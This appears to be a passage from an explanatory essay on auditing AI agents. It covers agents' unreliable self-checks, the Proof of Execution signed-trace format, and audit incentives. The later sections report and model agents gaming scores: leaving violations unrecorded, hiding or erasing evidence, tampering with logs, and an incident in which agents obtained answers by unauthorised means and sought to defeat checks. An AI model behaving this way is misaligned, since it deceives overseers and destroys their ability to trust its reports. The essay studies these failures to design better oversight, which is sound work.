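- In one case, it was in a file with the right name, but in a directory that the search did not cover.
- In one case, the check had returned a failure that the researchers could not explain. The promised code was within the area searched, so the failure must have come from a condition that nobody had written down. They relabelled this verdict "not reproducible".

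The paper reports that 40% of the claims failed. Typed verdicts would instead classify six of the ten repairs as confirmed, two as in the wrong place and two as undecided. One of the undecided verdicts resulted from too narrow a search and the other from the verifier. None of the ten repairs was missing, although finding the code does not prove that it works. For the two in the wrong place, the check cannot show whether the agent edited the wrong file or only named the wrong one.

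Another of the paper's tests shows how a badly stated rule can produce false findings. The test required the named file to have changed at or after the announcement, and three claims failed. But an agent that repairs a file and then announces the repair will fail this test unless someone changes the file again later.

Lei and Lei run the platform, operate the agent and did the checking themselves. Ten claims from one platform are also weak evidence about agents in general. The most useful result is probably the verdict they could not reproduce. To repeat a check, an outsider needs the exact condition the verifier tested and a copy of the files as they were on the day of the original check.

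Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied self-checks on a larger scale. They had ten agents attempt the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times each. For each run, they found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state and ran the benchmark's official test on it. They then compared the test result with the outcome of the agent's own checks, which had one of three labels:

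- "error", if the checks exposed a defect;
- "no-error", if the checks finished and exposed none;
- "unresolved", if they gave no usable result, for example because of a time-out.

| Measure | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Checks with a usable result | 99.4% |
| "Error" results that were right | 92.7% |
| Wrong solutions that the checks exposed | 61.4% |
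| "No-error" results that were right | 51.5% |

An "error" result is strong evidence that a solution is wrong, but a "no-error" result is only weak evidence that it is correct. On average, 32% of the first complete solutions were correct, and a "no-error" result raised the chance of a correct solution to only about 52%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the chance rose from 49% to 67%, and for the small Qwen3.5-9B from 12% to 30%. When the agents' checks rightly exposed an error, the agents ended with a correct solution in only about half of the cases.

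A "no-error" result is closer to RV-LTL's "presumably true" than to "satisfied", because it means only that no defect has appeared so far. If these self-checks were counted as decided verdicts, their coverage would be above 99%, although nearly half of the passes were wrong. A pass is stronger evidence if the check tests exactly what the task requires. In one task, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof that a proof-checking program would accept. The agent ran that program on its first version, which failed, and then corrected the proof.

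The official test determined whether each solution was correct, but language models located the first complete solution and assigned the labels. On 20 runs whose labels people had corrected, the three models were right in 77% to 87% of cases. All ten agents ran in the same software framework, and agents might check differently in another.

### Proof of Execution

If neither the agent nor a judge is fully reliable, the shop can give the bank the means to recompute part of the verdict. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a format for this. They define an execution as a triple (C, T, R):

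- C is the contract. It names who is acting, what they may do, which version of the policy applies and how long the permission lasts.
- T is the event stream. Each event has a signature and contains the fingerprint of the event before it, so a later change to one event breaks the chain.
- R is the replay context. It fixes the versions of the planner, the policy and the tools, the random seeds, and the outside inputs the agent received, such as replies from a payment service.

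A gateway approves or refuses each proposed action, and a separate recorder seals the events. A validator then checks that the record is well formed and that five conditions hold:

1. The run starts with a signed approval under a contract that is in force.
2. Every action with an effect follows a gateway approval that covers it.
3. No action with an effect follows a refusal on the same branch of the run.
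4. The fingerprints, signatures and order of events are consistent.
5. The inputs and versions recorded for each event match the replay context.

If all these conditions hold, the validator returns "valid". Otherwise it returns "invalid" with a list of the failed conditions, so its verdicts are typed but have no third value. If the record lacks an input it should contain, the run is invalid. The bank should therefore read "invalid" as "not proven" until it has looked at the reason.

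Suppose the refund agent pays a customer 40 euros and the shop sends the bank the contract, events and replay context, along with the public keys and the list of revoked contracts. The bank can answer some questions for itself:

| Question | Can the bank recompute the answer? |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the recorded events later? | Yes, from the fingerprints and signatures |
| Did the gateway approve the refund before the agent paid? | Yes, from the events and the contract |
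| Do the recorded inputs lead to the same result again? | Yes, if the record contains every input and the replay software behaves deterministically |
| Did the agent do anything that nobody recorded? | No |
| Did the agent use an input that nobody declared? | No |
| Was the customer's complaint true? | No |
| Was it wise to allow such refunds? | No |

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often the validator can accept a run that breaks one of the system's guarantees. If the gateway and the recorder are uncompromised, the probability is at most

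negligible cryptographic terms + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock,

where ε_tc is the probability of an unrecorded action, ε_dep that of an undeclared input and ε_clock that of a fault in the recorder's clock. These three numbers depend on how well the shop runs its system, and better cryptography does not reduce them. If one run in a hundred contains an unrecorded action, the proof cannot promise an error rate below 1%.

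The paper suggests a way to make unrecorded actions rarer. Only one component holds the credentials for making changes, and before each change it must get a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder. In the shop, only the payment component would have access to the account, and it could not pay until the recorder had stored the event. Every payment would then have an entry unless the credentials leaked.

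In tests of a prototype on a single machine, with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack, the validator rejected every trace that the developers had tampered with or that bypassed the gateway. It rejected no intact trace. The design makes these results almost inevitable, and Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company that built the system, say the results confirm that the mechanism works, not that it is secure. Proof of Execution added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. The full record may contain customer data, which the shop cannot simply pass to the bank. The paper leaves open how to prove validity without revealing the whole trace.

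### Authentic records and correct judgements

A record is authentic if it comes from the stated source and nobody has changed it since. Authenticity does not guarantee that the record is true or complete. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes three limits of authenticity: an intact record can be false, a record signed by an agent can document a breach of policy, and a record with an outside anchor (a fingerprint held by a third party) can omit an event.

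The same applies to a signed verdict. If a judge finds the reason for a refund adequate and the verifier signs that verdict, the signature proves which verifier returned it and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it isn't evidence that the reason was adequate. To check that, the bank would have to look at the customer's complaint and apply R4 itself, and it might disagree with the judge.

Authenticity also doesn't make a source independent. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in multi-agent systems, says the central weakness of such investigations is that the suspects produce the record. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's own log records three e-mails, while a gateway outside the agent's control records four. The agent's log might be authentic in every technical sense and still lack the fourth e-mail. The same paper considers an approval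 recorded by the agent's own interface. That record shows that somebody's account produced a click, but not that a manager approved the action.

The verifier may also need to be independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats the auditor's organisation, model and evidence separately. It calculates the result for an outside firm that has good evidence but whose auditing agent comes from the same model family as the audited agent. For three of four kinds of fault, the firm would find and report only 8.9% of those the audited agent had missed. This figure depends on the paper's assumptions and is not a measurement, but Bhardwaj and colleagues' finding that two agents on the same model tend to fail together gives the concern some support.

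### When a gap costs less than a violation

A third verdict can make evidence less reliable. Suppose the shop deducts 100 euros from its supplier's fee for every violated check and 5 euros for every undecided one. A violation without a record then costs the supplier 95 euros less than a violation with one. Even without dishonest intent, the supplier may be slow to repair a log whose gaps save it money. The agent can also learn to leave violations unrecorded if its training rewards undecided checks more than proven violations.

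The shop could review a random share p of the undecided checks and charge an extra penalty P for each violation it finds. If the review always finds the violation, a gap saves nothing on average once

5 + pP ≥ 100.

With a penalty of P = 100, the shop would have to review 95% of the undecided checks, but with P = 1,000, 9.5% would be enough. This is a standard idea in the economics of law enforcement, where inspections can be rare if the penalty is large. Even a large penalty doesn't help if the evidence no longer exists, because the review then finds nothing.

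The working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that understand how they are scored. A company that trains an agent can set penalties in the training objective as high as it likes, whereas a person can lose only what they own. In the paper's model, rare random audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance which cases the auditor will choose. If the agent can erase the evidence, the company has to reduce what the agent gains from a violation, make concealment harder, or leave fewer opportunities for it.

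In the model, stronger auditing also makes the violations it fails to deter better hidden. If a shop tightened its audits and then saw fewer "violated" verdicts, it could not be sure that the agent was behaving better. It would also have to check whether the share of undecided verdicts had risen, and even that check would miss a false record that looked complete.

The model is theoretical and the paper has not been peer reviewed, but the July attack on Hugging Face gives it some relevance. Gans and Holden recount that many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader did not check this. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical model of the same incident, finds that a more credible check gives agents a stronger reason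 to tamper with the record if they can reach it. The paper does not conclude that auditing is a mistake. Telling agents that there is no check would remove the motive to tamper, but it would also tell them that cheating goes undetected.

In an experiment with Qwen models, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine. This need not contradict Gans and Holden's case for rare audits, because their agents understand the scoring rule from the start. A model in training may respond mainly to fines it has received, and rare fines give it few examples. The experiment also found that random audits and audits of cases above a suspicion threshold worked about equally well per audit, but when audits used the threshold, a small excess of cases (3.7%) collected just below it. A team that reviews only the most suspicious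 cases should therefore add some random ones.

Three changes would give the supplier less reason to leave evidence missing. The most direct is to charge as much for a missing record as for a violation. The charge should apply only to records that the supplier or its agent had to produce, as in the sample clause on undecided checks. Otherwise, the supplier would also pay when the shop's own recorder failed.

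Keeping the log where the agent cannot change it deals with the cause more directly. The gateway that recorded the fourth e-mail does this, and so do the completion contracts that observe a service from outside the agent's session. An outside log records only the actions that pass through it, so the shop also has to block routes that bypass it. The source of each entry matters too, as the planted account entries in Kekatos and colleagues' tests showed.

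The last change is to give credit for stopping, which Gans and Holden propose as a way to reduce the gain from a violation. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and nothing for admitting that it cannot. If it cheats, it gets 10 points when the verifier misses it and nothing when the verifier catches it. Cheating then scores higher on average than stopping unless the verifier catches every case. If an honest stop earns 4 points, cheating loses its advantage once the verifier catches 60% of cases, because its average score is then 10 × 0.4 = 4. Also deducting 10 points for detected cheating would lower that threshold to 30%.

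The same reasoning supports credit for disclosure. If the refund agent reports that it may have sent customer data to the courier, the shop can act before the damage spreads, so the agent should lose fewer points for a leak it reports than for one an audit discovers later. It should still score lower than if it had avoided the leak, or it would gain by leaking data and then confessing. Credit for stopping should also be limited. If stopping earns 4 points, an agent that maximises its score would abandon any task it had less than a 40% chance of completing honestly, including some it would have finished.
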